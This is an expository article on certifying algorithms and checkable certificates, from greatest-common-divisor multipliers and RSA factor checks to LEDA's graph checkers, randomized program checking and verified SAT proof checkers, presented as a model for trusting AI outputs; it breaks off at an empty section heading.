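# Certifying algorithms and checkable certificates as a way to trust AI outputs

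## What a certificate is and what it leaves to be trusted

A certifying algorithm returns each answer with evidence that a second, simpler procedure can use to confirm the answer is correct. Computer scientists developed the idea to protect users from bugs in complicated software. A user can check the evidence without trusting, or even understanding, whatever produced the answer. The answer could also come from a person or an AI system, and some researchers now propose the same approach for AI outputs.

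The greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, meaning the largest number that divides both without remainder, makes a small example. Suppose someone reports that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18, and adds an equation:

18 = 4 · 252 − 5 · 198

Since 252 = 14 · 18 and 198 = 11 · 18, the number 18 divides both. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 4 · 252 and 5 · 198, so it divides their difference, which is 1008 − 990 = 18, and cannot be larger than 18. This proves that 18 is the greatest common divisor. The proof holds however the 4 and the 5 were found, even if they were a lucky guess.

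Both facts are necessary. An equation also exists for 36, since 36 = 8 · 252 − 10 · 198, but 36 does not divide 198. The number 9 divides both inputs but has no equation, because every sum of multiples of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18. A wrong answer fails at least one of the two tests, whatever multipliers come with it. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues prove the general rule in their survey *Certifying Algorithms* (2010): if g divides a and b, and g = xa + yb for some integers x and y, then g is the greatest common divisor of a and b.

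The multipliers take little computation to find. Euclid's method divides repeatedly: 252 = 1 · 198 + 54, then 198 = 3 · 54 + 36, then 54 = 1 · 36 + 18, and 18 divides 36. Working backwards gives 18 = 54 − 36 = 4 · 54 − 198 = 4 · 252 − 5 · 198. GMP, a software library for arithmetic on very large numbers, has a function that returns the multipliers along with the divisor. According to its manual page *Extended GCD*, the running time grows with the size of the inputs at the same rate whether or not the multipliers are computed.

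Factoring is a much harder case, and here an AI system did part of the work. The RSA numbers are challenge problems, each the product of two large primes, which cryptographers use to gauge the security of RSA encryption. On 19 September 2026 Stephen Weis, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, factored one of them with the company's model Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the 270-digit number and its two 135-digit factors. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), the search took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to one graphics processor running for thirty years.

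Checking the result takes a computer a tiny fraction of a second. Schoolbook multiplication of two 135-digit numbers needs 135 · 135 = 18,225 products of single digits, plus the additions. If the product equals the challenge number, the two numbers are factors of it. Checking that both factors are prime is a separate step, which standard primality tests do quickly at this size. (The fastest tests use random numbers and can mistake a composite number for a prime, but repeating them makes the probability of this as small as the tester likes.) A reader can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 · 489 = 449,391, which ends in 391, as the challenge number does. Many wrong pairs would also pass this test, so only the full product confirms the factorization.

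The factors would be just as convincing if Weis had kept the software secret, but they prove nothing about how the search went. Readers have to rely on testimony that it took ten days, and that Claude coordinated computing capacity and did not discover a new algorithm, as Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) reports. Nor do the factors show how safe longer keys are. When an engineer factored the previous record number, RSA-260, sixteen days earlier, Cook (2026), in *New RSA number factored*, estimated that a 2048-bit key, the minimum size now recommended, would take roughly ten billion times more effort. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, also judged such keys out of reach of classical computers. Both are estimates that depend on which factoring algorithms people know, and they can't be checked by multiplication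 as the factors can.

### Producer, certificate and checker

In general, a *producer*, which may be a program, a person or an AI system, receives an input x and returns an answer y with a *certificate* w, also called a witness. A small program called the *checker* then receives x, y and w and either accepts or rejects. Acceptance is supposed to establish the *formal statement*, which is the exact claim about x and y in machine-readable form. In the first example, x is the pair 252 and 198, y is 18, and w is the pair of multipliers 4 and −5. In the factoring example, checking the product requires only x and y, so w is empty.

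The checker has to work from the original input x. If the producer could alter x before the checker read it, the checker might accept a correct answer for a different input. McConnell and colleagues recommend that the checker either keep a private copy of the input or monitor every change to it. They also mention a related mistake in checking sorting programs. A checker that confirms only that the output list is in order will accept a list that is missing half its entries, so it must also compare the contents with those of the original list.

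A checker's acceptance is worth something only if the checker has *soundness*, meaning it never accepts a certificate for a false claim. A checker that rejects everything is sound but useless, so correct answers should also come with certificates that pass. Rejecting good certificates wastes effort, whereas accepting a certificate for a false claim makes an error look proven.

Rejection therefore gives much less information than acceptance. If the producer had sent 18 with the multipliers 4 and −4, the checker would have computed 1008 − 792 = 216 and rejected, although 18 is the right answer. A rejected certificate means that the producer has not shown the claim, which may still be true. The user should not rely on the answer, and the programmer knows that the producer made a mistake in the answer or in the evidence for it.

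### What remains in the trusted base

The *trusted base* is everything whose failure could cause a false claim to be accepted. It excludes the producer but includes the checker, the compiler that turned the checker into machine code, the hardware, any axioms the reasoning rests on, and the human interpretation of the formal statement.

Even a check as simple as the one for 18 can go wrong here. Suppose the checker runs on a processor that keeps only the last eight binary digits of each result, so that every number above 255 is replaced by its remainder on division by 256. A producer reports that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 2, with the multipliers 49 and 1. The number 2 does divide both. The sum 49 · 252 + 1 · 198 is 12,546, which is 49 · 256 + 2, so the processor returns 2 and the checker accepts a false answer. The theorem behind the test is sound and the program follows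 it line by line, but the theorem is about ordinary integers and the processor computes only remainders modulo 256.

Real checkers have failed for more ordinary reasons. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) describes a checker in a published book that was meant to confirm that a set of pairs is as large as possible when nobody may belong to two pairs. It didn't test whether anybody belonged to two. The paper also lists what a full proof of soundness must cover: that the program performs the intended tests, that passing them implies the claim, and that the data in memory faithfully represent the mathematical objects in the theorem. The eight-digit processor fails the last requirement. Hardware can also be at fault. One version of Intel's Pentium chip made division errors because a lookup table was incomplete, and the check for 18 relies on division.

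A person has to read the formal statement, because no program can take over that part of the trusted base. The name "RSA-896" counts binary digits and "RSA-260" counts decimal ones, so RSA-260 is much larger than its name might suggest. Someone who misread the label could mistake a correct factorisation for evidence of something else. The gap between a formal statement and what people take it to mean can be much wider when the statement is a rule for an AI agent's conduct. Gabbay (2026) proposes in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* that agents attach certificates to their actions, and grants that such a certificate does not prove the formal specification to be the right one.

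### When a certificate is possible

The method works only for claims that can be stated formally. These include arithmetic and many claims about graphs, programs and theorems. "This contract is fair" does not qualify unless the parties first agree on a definition of fairness that a machine can apply. Their disagreement may then be about the definition.

A certifying algorithm also needs a certificate of manageable size. The greatest common divisor always has one, because the multipliers never have to be larger than the two inputs. For other claims, particularly claims that something never happens, the shortest known evidence may be too long to store or read.

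Finally, checking an answer has to be simpler than finding it or take less computation. The record factorization took 30 GPU-years to find and takes one multiplication to check. In LEDA, a library of graph algorithms, the module that finds a largest set of pairs has 280 lines and its checker has 26. For two small numbers, the check saves almost no time, but a person can see why it suffices. McConnell and colleagues insist on that kind of understanding. A producer could offer a log of every step it took as its certificate, and a checker could easily replay the log. But acceptance would show only that the program ran as written, not that the program is right, which was the original question.

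How hard these conditions are to meet depends a good deal on the form of the claim. An *existence claim* has the form "there is an x with property P", and one example proves it. For instance, Weis's factors prove that RSA-896 has a factor other than 1 and itself. A *universal claim* has the form "every x has property P". One counterexample refutes it, but examples prove it only if they cover every case. Universal claims can still have short certificates. For instance, you could confirm that no number above 18 divides both 252 and 198 by trying the 180 numbers from 19 to 198. The equation proves it in one line, because the argument from it holds for any d. With inputs of 300 digits, the trials could not be finished in practice, but the equation would still fit on a page.

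### One answer and every answer

A certificate is evidence for one answer to one input, and it gives no assurance that the same producer will be right next time. That is a weaker result than *program verification*, a mathematical proof that a program is correct for every permitted input. In testing, a tester runs the program on inputs whose correct answers are already known and infers, without proof, that it will be correct on other inputs. Certificates make testing stronger because the checker can judge the program's result on any input, including inputs to which nobody knew the answer beforehand.

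The programming language Go recently relied on a formal proof that did not apply to its code. Go's standard library uses a version of Euclid's extended method when generating RSA keys. The key generator needs a modular inverse of e, which is a number d such that e · d leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. Comments in the code justified it by citing an existing proof for BoringSSL, a cryptographic library from Google. Arquint (2026), in *GCD*, tried to carry the proof over and found that Go's code differed from BoringSSL's in how it updated the multipliers and in the range of inputs it allowed. Each difference broke conditions on which the proof relied. The code's author and three reviewers had missed both.

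At that stage nobody had a valid proof that the Go code was correct. Arquint and one of the maintainers of Go's cryptographic code still concluded that the flaw could at worst make key generation fail with an error, because the generator checks each inverse and would catch a wrong one before it went into a key.

Arquint then proved in general that the old code was correct, using Gobra, a verification tool for Go, and the proof assistant Lean. The faulty update does occur, for instance with the inputs 1 and 3, but only after the algorithm has found the divisor, and the damaged values never reach the result. Accepted certificates could not have established this, however many there were, because each covers only one pair of numbers. Arquint also verified a corrected version, which runs 24% faster on average. Gobra checks both proofs in about 34 seconds, so it can recheck them after every change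 to the code. The BoringSSL proof, by contrast, has no formal link to the program it describes, so it will still pass if a programmer edits that program.

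## Graph algorithms that justify each answer

Go's code for the modular inverse turned out to be correct, although the proof cited in its comments did not apply. Conversely, LEDA, the graph library whose matching checker has 26 lines, once had an incorrect planarity test even though the test followed an algorithm with a sound proof.

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, joining some pairs of them. It is planar if it can be drawn on paper without edges crossing. Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher started the LEDA software library in 1989. From 1991 it included a planarity test, which had been tested on only a few graphs. McConnell and colleagues recount that in 1993 a researcher sent Mehlhorn and Näher a graph that the program had classed as non-planar, along with a drawing of it in which no edges crossed. Mehlhorn and Näher took some days to find the bug.

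The drawing needed no further evidence, but the program had answered "no" without giving any. Users accepted such answers partly because they knew the underlying algorithm was correct. Mehlhorn and Näher concluded that a program should justify each answer in a way its user can easily check. Around 1995, they made this a design rule for the library, according to *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow, 2019). Writing the checkers also forced them to state each problem exactly. One program turned out to work only for graphs in which every vertex has an edge, a condition nobody had written down.

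### A colouring or an odd cycle

A graph is two-colourable if someone can colour each vertex red or green so that every edge joins a red vertex to a green one. When the answer is yes, the colouring is the certificate, and the checker checks each edge. When the answer is no, the certificate is an odd cycle, a closed route along an odd number of edges. Colours have to alternate along the route, so after an odd number of steps the starting vertex would need both colours.

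The usual method for finding a colouring produces either certificate with little extra work. It colours one vertex red, its neighbours green, their uncoloured neighbours red and so on, and records which neighbour gave each vertex its colour. If an edge has the same colour at both ends, the program follows the records back from each end until the two routes meet. Because the ends share a colour, the routes are either both even or both odd in length, so together with the edge they form a cycle with an odd number of edges.

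There is also a theorem that every graph without a two-colouring contains an odd cycle. The programmer relies on it to guarantee that the search always ends with a certificate. The user doesn't need it, because if it were false, some correct answers would lack certificates but no accepted answer would be wrong.

### An embedding or a forbidden subgraph

The planarity program that Mehlhorn, Mutzel and Näher describe in *An Implementation of the Hopcroft and Tarjan Planarity Test and Embedding Algorithm* also has a certificate for each answer. For a planar graph the obvious one is a drawing, but checking a drawing for crossings quickly is not easy. The program instead returns, for each vertex, a list of its edges in anticlockwise order. The checker uses these lists to trace the regions of the drawing, called faces. It arrives at a vertex along one edge, leaves along the next edge in that vertex's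 list, and continues until it is back where it started. It repeats this until it has walked every edge once in each direction. For a connected graph with n vertices, m edges and f such circuits, it accepts if

n + f = m + 2

This is Euler's formula. To see why it suffices, we can delete edges one at a time, always choosing an edge with different circuits on its two sides. Each deletion merges the two circuits, so m and f both fall by one and the equation still holds. When only one circuit remains, the equation becomes n = m + 1, so the remaining graph is a tree, which can be drawn without crossings. We can then put the edges back in reverse order. Each one splits a single face in two, so it crosses no other edge.

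A graph with four vertices, each joined to the other three, can be drawn as a triangle with the fourth vertex in the middle. Tracing gives four circuits of three steps each, so vertices plus circuits (4 + 4) equals edges plus two (6 + 2). If the producer mistakenly lists the middle vertex's edges clockwise while listing the others counterclockwise, tracing gives one circuit of three steps and one of nine. The checker then rejects the certificate because 4 + 2 is not 8, even though the graph is planar.

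The certificate for a non-planar graph is a Kuratowski subgraph. It consists of either five vertices all joined to one another, or two groups of three vertices with every vertex in one group joined to every vertex in the other. Each connection may run through additional vertices, as long as the connections don't meet on the way. These additional vertices don't affect whether the subgraph can be drawn without crossings, so it is enough to prove that neither of the two basic graphs can be drawn that way.

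Five vertices all joined to one another cannot be drawn in the plane without crossings. This graph has 10 edges, so by Euler's formula the drawing would need 7 faces. Each face has at least three edges around it and each edge borders at most two faces, which allows at most 6 faces (20/3, rounded down). The graph that joins each of three vertices to each of three others cannot be drawn this way either. It has 9 edges and would need 5 faces. It is two-colourable, so all its cycles are even and each face needs at least four edges, which allows at most 4 faces (18/4, rounded down).

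A very simple program can find a Kuratowski subgraph by going through the edges and deleting each one whose removal leaves a non-planar graph. The edges that remain form the subgraph. The program calls the planarity test repeatedly, and nobody had reason to trust that test in 1993, but this doesn't matter because the checker examines only the final subgraph. The method was slow, and Mehlhorn and Näher later replaced it with one whose running time is proportional to the size of the graph. In LEDA's *Example Planarity Testing*, the input is a graph of ten vertices all joined to one another, and a separate function checks the subgraph that the test returns. According to McConnell and colleagues, certifying planarity takes between two and ten times as long as the plain test.

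### A labelling that bounds every matching

Planarity and two-colouring are yes-or-no questions. If a problem asks for the best solution, the certificate has to show that no better one exists, and listing all the alternatives is usually impractical. One such problem is finding the largest matching in a graph, where a matching is a set of edges no two of which share an endpoint.

The certificate, which goes back to a theorem that Jack Edmonds published in 1965, is an *odd-set cover*. It gives each vertex a whole number from 0 upwards as a label, so that every edge either has an endpoint labelled 1 or joins two vertices with the same label, which must be 2 or more. If nᵢ is the number of vertices labelled i, then no matching has more edges than

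n₁ + Σ ⌊nᵢ/2⌋

where the sum runs over all labels from 2 upwards and the brackets mean rounding down. For the proof, take any matching. Each of its edges with an endpoint labelled 1 uses up a vertex with that label, and no two edges can use the same one, so there are at most n₁ such edges. Every other edge joins two vertices with the same label i and uses up both, so there are at most ⌊nᵢ/2⌋ of those for each i. A matching that reaches the bound is therefore as large as possible.

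In a ring of five vertices, a matching can contain two of the five edges, which leaves one vertex unmatched. Labelling every vertex 2 proves that no matching is larger. Every edge then joins two vertices labelled 2, so the labelling is a valid cover. With no vertices labelled 1 and five labelled 2, the bound is 0 + ⌊5/2⌋ = 2. The label 1 alone would not prove this, because at least three vertices would need it for every edge to have an endpoint labelled 1, and the bound would then be at least 3.

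Edmonds also showed that every graph has an odd-set cover of the same size as its largest matching. That proof is hard, and again only the programmer needs it.

### The witness property

McConnell and colleagues put these examples into a common form. A program has a *precondition* φ(x), which says what inputs it accepts, and a *postcondition* ψ(x, y), which says what makes y a correct answer for x. LEDA's planarity test, for instance, needs a graph in which no edge joins a vertex to itself. A predicate W(x, y, w) collects the tests that the certificate w must pass. The *witness property* is the requirement that, for all x, y and w,

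if φ(x) and W(x, y, w), then ψ(x, y).

For matchings, W requires that y is a set of edges of the graph, no two edges in y share an endpoint, w is an odd-set cover, and the bound equals the number of edges in y. The proof above establishes the witness property. McConnell and colleagues also require that this proof be simple and that deciding W be easy, and they deliberately leave "simple" and "easy" informal.

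Preconditions complicate certification because a user can supply an input that breaks them. Binary search finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range where the number could be. A search for 7 in the list 2, 5, 9, 14 returns "not found", and the certificate is the neighbours 5 and 9, since 7 lies between them. On the unsorted list 2, 5, 9, 7, the search returns the same answer and certificate, although 7 is there. The certificate proves only that either 7 is missing or the list is not sorted. Checking the order would mean reading the whole list, which binary search is meant to avoid.

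A program of this sort is *certifying* in the ordinary sense. It halts on every input and proves that either the answer is correct or the precondition fails, without showing which. A *strongly certifying* program also shows which. One of the survey's examples colours planar graphs with five colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Given any graph, it returns either such a colouring or a proof that the graph is not planar. Some non-planar graphs also have five-colourings, so the program is not a planarity test. A *weakly certifying* program gives the same guarantee as an ordinary certifying one whenever it halts, but it may run forever on inputs that violate the precondition. For example, a program that guesses solutions to a puzzle at random until one fits will never stop if the puzzle has no solution. If every input satisfies the precondition, the three definitions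 are equivalent.

### Why universality helps so little

McConnell and colleagues knew of more than a hundred certifying algorithms in 2010, and *Certifying Software Verification* (Beyer, 2025) extends the approach to tools that verify other software. In their survey, McConnell and colleagues conclude that every program could deliver certificates under one condition, though they say they had set out to prove the opposite.

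Suppose we have a deterministic program P that accepts every input, and a formal proof that P always halts with a correct answer. The certificate for an output y on input x can then consist of the text of P, the proof and a complete record of P's run on x. The checker verifies the proof and replays the run. If both succeed, y is P's output on x and is therefore correct. Producing the certificate slows P down by at most a constant factor.

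The argument is valid but of little practical use, as the survey acknowledges, because people turn to certificates when they can't prove the whole program correct. Anyone with such a proof could verify it once and then run P without certificates. The checker also has to contain a proof checker and an interpreter for P's programming language, and replaying the run takes at least as long as the original computation. For matchings, this would replace a 26-line checker with one longer than the 280-line program being checked. Still, the theorem gives some encouragement to people looking for natural certificates. In 2010 nobody had a fast one for *three-connectedness*, the property that a graph stays connected after any two vertices are removed. Tests for it ran in time proportional to the size of the graph, but the best certifying method needed time proportional to the square of the number of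 vertices.

A task with a precondition can have a weakly certifying solution but no ordinary certifying one. An example is running a given program s on an input x, with the precondition that s halts on x. An ordinary certifying solution would have to halt even when s does not. If a program H did this, always halting and returning the right result whenever s halts, somebody could write a program D that takes a program's text, runs H on that text with the same text as input, and returns something different from H's result. D always halts because H does. When D is given its own text, H must therefore return D's result, but D returns something different from H's result. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

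### Checking without a certificate

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a related idea, called *program checking*, from 1989 onwards. Their checker tests a program's answer on one input without a certificate. It may make random choices, call the same program on other inputs and compare the results. The checker accepts with high probability if the program is correct on all inputs, and rejects with high probability if the answer being tested is wrong. If that answer is right but the program is wrong on other inputs, the checker may accept or reject. McConnell and colleagues object that Blum and Kannan allow any checker that runs in reasonable time, however complex, and assume it is correct, whereas a certifying algorithm is supposed to have a checker simple enough to get right.

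Some answers can be checked without a certificate or a second call to the program. An old test for multiplication, casting out nines, replaces each number by its remainder on division by 9. For 12 · 13 the remainders are 3 and 4, their product 12 leaves 3, and the correct result 156 also leaves 3. But the wrong result 165 leaves 3 too. The test misses any error that is a multiple of 9, which includes every error made by swapping two digits. Dividing by 7 instead catches this one, because 12 · 13 leaves 2 and 165 leaves 4. Choosing the divisor at random from a large set of primes makes any given error unlikely to get through.

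Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test of this kind for matrices in 1977. Suppose a program outputs C as the product of two n × n matrices A and B, with all entries 0 or 1 and arithmetic modulo 2. The checker picks a random vector x of n zeros and ones, computes A(Bx) and Cx, and accepts if they are equal. Because it never multiplies A by B, its work grows with n², while the work of schoolbook multiplication grows with n³. For n = 1,000, the check takes about three million multiplications and the schoolbook method takes a billion.

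If C is correct, the test always accepts. If C is wrong, it rejects with probability at least 1/2, because AB − C has a nonzero row z, which has a 1 in some position k. Whatever the other entries of x are, exactly one of the two possible values of x's kth entry makes z · x equal to 1, and then the two vectors differ. Each repetition with a new random vector at least halves the chance of error, so after 20 rounds a wrong product is accepted with probability below one in a million.

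This probability comes from the checker's random choices, and the bound holds for every wrong matrix C, including one that a malicious producer designed. But the producer must not know the vectors in advance, or it could construct a wrong C that passes. The checker's source of random numbers is therefore part of the trusted base.

### Verifying the checkers

For years, when asked who checks the checkers, Mehlhorn answered that they are too simple to get wrong. He and Harald Ganzinger tried to verify some of them formally around 2000 and failed. A new group succeeded about ten years later. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2013) describes proofs for three checkers, one each for connectedness, shortest paths and matchings.

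They used VCC, an automatic verifier for C programs, to prove that each checker halts and accepts exactly when the predicate W holds. They used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, in which a small kernel checks every step, to prove the witness property. Together, these proofs mean that if the input satisfies the precondition and the checker accepts, the answer is formally proved correct.

| Checker | Lines of C | VCC annotations | Isabelle proofs |
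|---|---|---|---|
| Connectedness | 61 | 162 | 265 |
| Shortest paths | 107 | 318 | 477 |
| Matching | 124 | 263 | 482 |

The proofs and annotations come to 6.7 lines for each line of C. Building the framework and completing the first example took several months, but VCC rechecks its part for all three checkers in 10 seconds, and Isabelle checks the rest in well under a minute. For the matching checker, Alkassar and colleagues found it much harder to prove that the sum in the bound never overflows the computer's number format than to prove the logic of the odd-set cover. Overflow is the kind of mistake that let a false greatest common divisor through on the eight-digit processor.

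The work also exposed a flaw in LEDA's own matching checker, which never tested whether the edges of the matching belong to the graph. In the code that Abdulaziz and colleagues reprint, the checker uses only the length of the matching. For the ring of five vertices, it would accept a list containing the same edge twice, or two edges from some other graph. The odd-set cover proves that no matching has more than two edges, but the program never checks that the list is a matching. The verified version tests that the edges belong to the graph and that no two of them share a vertex.

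The group still had to trust VCC, the automatic prover behind it and Isabelle's kernel. They translated the definitions from VCC to Isabelle by hand and then gave VCC the witness property as an axiom, so a mistake in the translation could have introduced a false axiom. They also verified C versions of the checkers, although LEDA is written in C++. For connectedness, they covered only "yes" answers.

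Noschinski, Rizkallah and Mehlhorn, in *Verification of Certifying Computations through AutoCorres and Simpl*, then did the entire verification in Isabelle. This removed VCC and the hand translation from the trusted base but added a program that translates C code into Isabelle's language. They consider this program much simpler than VCC. Rizkallah (2015), in *Verification of Program Computations*, judges that this approach gives stronger guarantees, although its tools were less mature.

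Redoing the connectedness checker revealed a weakness that the earlier proof had missed. The certificate for a connected graph is a tree that reaches every vertex and records each vertex's distance from the root, but the first version could store distances only up to 65,535. A chain of 200,000 vertices is connected, but from any root some vertex is at least 100,000 steps away, so no valid certificate would fit. The checker was sound and its proof was correct, but it would have rejected every certificate for such a graph.

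Noschinski and colleagues also verified the checker for Kuratowski subgraphs. They formally define a planar graph as one with no Kuratowski subgraph, without referring to drawings. Showing that a graph with such a subgraph cannot be drawn without crossings takes a counting argument with Euler's formula, which their proof does not include.

Certificates let users detect when LEDA's matching program gives a wrong answer, but they don't prove that it always finds a largest matching. Mehlhorn's group also briefly considered verifying the program itself, which has 330 lines and takes more than 20 pages to explain, but gave up after estimating that the work would take several person-years. By 2019 Abdulaziz and colleagues had largely finished verifying the underlying algorithm in Isabelle, though not LEDA's implementation of it.

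## SAT solvers and proofs that no solution exists

LEDA's certificates are short because mathematicians found the right theorem for each problem, such as Edmonds's theorem on matchings. SAT solvers solve a much more general problem, and nobody knows a comparably short certificate for its "no" answers. A solver that answers "no" has to produce a list of small deductions, which has reached hundreds of terabytes for some famous problems.

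Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether the variables of a formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Solvers usually take the formula as a list of *clauses*. Each clause joins literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation, so a solution must make at least one literal in every clause true. Engineers use SAT solvers to check whether two circuit designs can ever behave differently, and mathematicians use them to check whether a structure with given properties exists. Baek, Carneiro and Heule (2021) explain in *A Flexible Proof Format for SAT Solver-Elaborator Communication* that modern solvers can often handle millions of variables, but have become so complex that it is hard to assume they are correct or to prove it.

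The certificate for a "satisfiable" answer is the assignment of values itself. The checker puts the values into the formula and looks for a true literal in each clause. An "unsatisfiable" answer means that every assignment makes at least one clause false. A formula with 300 variables has 2³⁰⁰ assignments, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no checker can try them all.

### Refuting a formula with six clauses

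The following example comes from Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*. The sign ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or".

1. x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃
2. x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃
3. x₁ ∨ ¬x₂
4. ¬x₁ ∨ x₂
5. ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃
6. ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃

The certificate adds new clauses to this list until it reaches one that no assignment can satisfy. The first new clause, number 7, is x₁ ∨ x₂. To test it, the checker assumes the opposite, that x₁ and x₂ are both false. Clause 1 can then be true only if x₃ is true, but that makes clause 2 false. This is a contradiction, so any assignment that satisfies the six clauses also satisfies x₁ ∨ x₂.

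Filling in the values that clauses force in this way is *unit propagation*. The whole test has the name *reverse unit propagation*, or RUP, because it starts from the negation of the new clause. The remaining four steps work the same way:

| New clause | Assumption | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 8: x₁ | x₁ is false | Clause 7 makes x₂ true, and clause 3 fails |
| 9: ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ | x₁ and x₂ are true | Clause 5 makes x₃ true, and clause 6 fails |
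| 10: ¬x₁ | x₁ is true | Clause 9 makes x₂ false, and clause 4 fails |
| 11: the empty clause | none | Clause 8 makes x₁ true, and clause 10 fails |

The empty clause has no literals, so no assignment makes it true. Any assignment that satisfied the original six clauses would also satisfy the five new ones, including the empty clause, so no such assignment exists.

With three variables, listing the eight assignments would be just as quick, and each breaks exactly one of the six clauses. The method saves work in larger formulas, where a clause such as x₁ ∨ x₂ rules out a quarter of all assignments at once. A solver finds such clauses during its ordinary search. It tries x₁ false and x₂ false, runs into the conflict between clauses 1 and 2, and records x₁ ∨ x₂ so that it won't repeat the attempt. To produce a certificate, it writes each recorded clause to a file. The file can become very long,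 and some formulas may have no short proof.

### Deletions, RAT steps and hints

Szeider's certificate also has two lines that delete clauses. They remove clause 2 after clause 8 is added, and clause 7 after clause 9 is added. The checker deletes them without any test because removing a clause can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. If the remaining clauses lead to the empty clause, the original formula was unsatisfiable too. If a solver deletes a clause that a later step needs, that step fails and the checker rejects the certificate. Deletions save a lot of memory. In one 491-gigabyte certificate, Szeider found that the clauses in use at any one time never exceeded 0.20% of all the clauses added.

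RUP steps add only clauses that follow from the others. Solvers also add some clauses that don't follow but never remove all of a formula's solutions. Suppose x₁ appears in some clauses of a formula and ¬x₁ in none. The formula may have solutions in which x₁ is false, so x₁ doesn't follow from it. But switching x₁ to true can't make any clause false. If the formula has a solution, it therefore has one with x₁ true, so the solver may add x₁ as a clause.

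The general rule is *resolution asymmetric tautology*, or RAT. Let C be the new clause and l one of its literals. For every existing clause D that contains ¬l, the checker combines C with the rest of D and runs the RUP test on the result. If all these tests succeed, C may be added, because any assignment that satisfies the existing clauses but not C can be made to satisfy them all by switching l to true. The switch makes C true and could only falsify clauses that contain ¬l. For each such clause D, the test showed that either C or the rest of D was true before the switch. Since C was false, the rest of D was true, and the switch doesn't affect it. Solvers use RAT steps, among other things, to exploit symmetry. If the solutions of a puzzle come in mirror-image pairs, the solver needs to search only half of the possibilities.

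The DRAT format combines additions of this kind with deletions, and for years after 2014 it was the only format that SAT competitions accepted. It is easy for solvers to write, but a DRAT file lists only the clauses, without the reasoning behind them. A checker that reads "add x₁ ∨ x₂" has to search for the clauses that justify the step, in this case clauses 1 and 2. In a large formula, a single step can require propagating thousands of values. Baek and colleagues estimate that checking a DRAT proof takes about twice as long as the solver took to find it.

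The LRAT format adds the missing information. Szeider's line for clause 8 is `8 1 0 7 3 0`. The first number is the clause's own number, the 1 stands for x₁, and the 7 and 3 are *hints*, the numbers of the clauses to use, in order. The zeros mark where each part ends. For a RAT step, the hints also cover every clause that contains ¬l. The checker no longer has to search for the clauses it needs, and Baek and colleagues describe the checking time as negligible next to the solving time. The hints don't need to be correct for the check to be sound, because if they are wrong, the propagation reaches no contradiction and the checker rejects the step.

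Solvers left the hints out because computing them can be slow and complicated for some kinds of deduction, and the effort is wasted if the formula turns out to be satisfiable. Baek and colleagues designed an intermediate format, FRAT, in which a solver gives whatever hints it has and a second program fills in the rest. This cut the median time for conversion to LRAT by more than 84%. One leading solver, CaDiCaL, can now write LRAT directly.

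A proof format also limits the kinds of reasoning a solver can use. Some solvers can treat "exactly one of these two is true" as an equation and solve many such equations together, as in school algebra. Expressing this reasoning in DRAT takes long proofs, so competition entrants have turned the technique off. The 2026 rules, on the SAT Competition's *Output Format* page, let entrants choose DPR, GRAT or VeriPB as their proof checker. Every entrant in the Main track must output a proof for each "unsatisfiable" answer.

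### Checkers with correctness proofs of their own

*Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016) introduced LRAT and describes a chain of three programs. The solver writes a DRAT proof. A fast, unverified program checks this proof and writes an LRAT version with hints. A small verified checker then tests the LRAT version against the original formula. Only the last program has to be trusted. Even if the middle program turned a faulty DRAT proof into a correct LRAT proof, the result would still be sound, because the final check depends only on the formula and the LRAT proof.

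Cruz-Filipe and colleagues built two such checkers, one in the proof assistant Coq and one in ACL2. A machine-checked proof shows that, for every formula and every certificate, if the Coq checker returns "true", the formula is unsatisfiable. This is the witness property that McConnell and colleagues asked for.

Faster verified checkers followed. The developers of cake_lpr proved it correct in the proof assistant HOL4, down to the machine code that runs on the processor. Lammich verified lrat_isa in Isabelle down to LLVM's intermediate language, which a compiler still has to translate into machine code. Szeider's own tool, lrat-catcher, runs a verified checker inside Lean, a proof assistant built around a small kernel, and returns a theorem that the formula is unsatisfiable. A mathematician can then use the theorem as a step in a longer proof, which is impossible with a bare "accepted" from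 a separate program. In return, the user has to trust Lean's compiler, which nobody has verified. Szeider compared these programs on a certificate of 276 megabytes:

| Checker | Verified | Processor time | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| lrat_isa | yes | 0.72 s | verdict |
| lrat-check | no | 2.77 s | verdict |
| cake_lpr | yes | 8.26 s | verdict |
| lrat-catcher | yes, but not its compiler | 13.1 s | Lean theorem |

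The comparison slightly favors lrat_isa because it read a more compact binary version of the file. Even so, verifying a checker evidently doesn't have to make it slow.

Szeider also deliberately damaged certificates and the checker's saved data in thirteen ways, such as changing a digit, swapping two parts or killing the solver halfway. Lean rejected all thirteen. These tests illustrate the soundness theorem but add little to it, because it already covers every possible input.

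Checking proofs still reduces performance when many processors work together. A group at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) develops Mallob, a solver for large parallel machines. KIT (2026) reports that Mallob's fastest version solved 300 formulas and won the 32-core track of the 2026 competition. A variant that checks its proofs in real time performed "significantly weaker", but it also used a different underlying solver, so the checking may account for only part of the difference.

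### Proofs of two hundred terabytes

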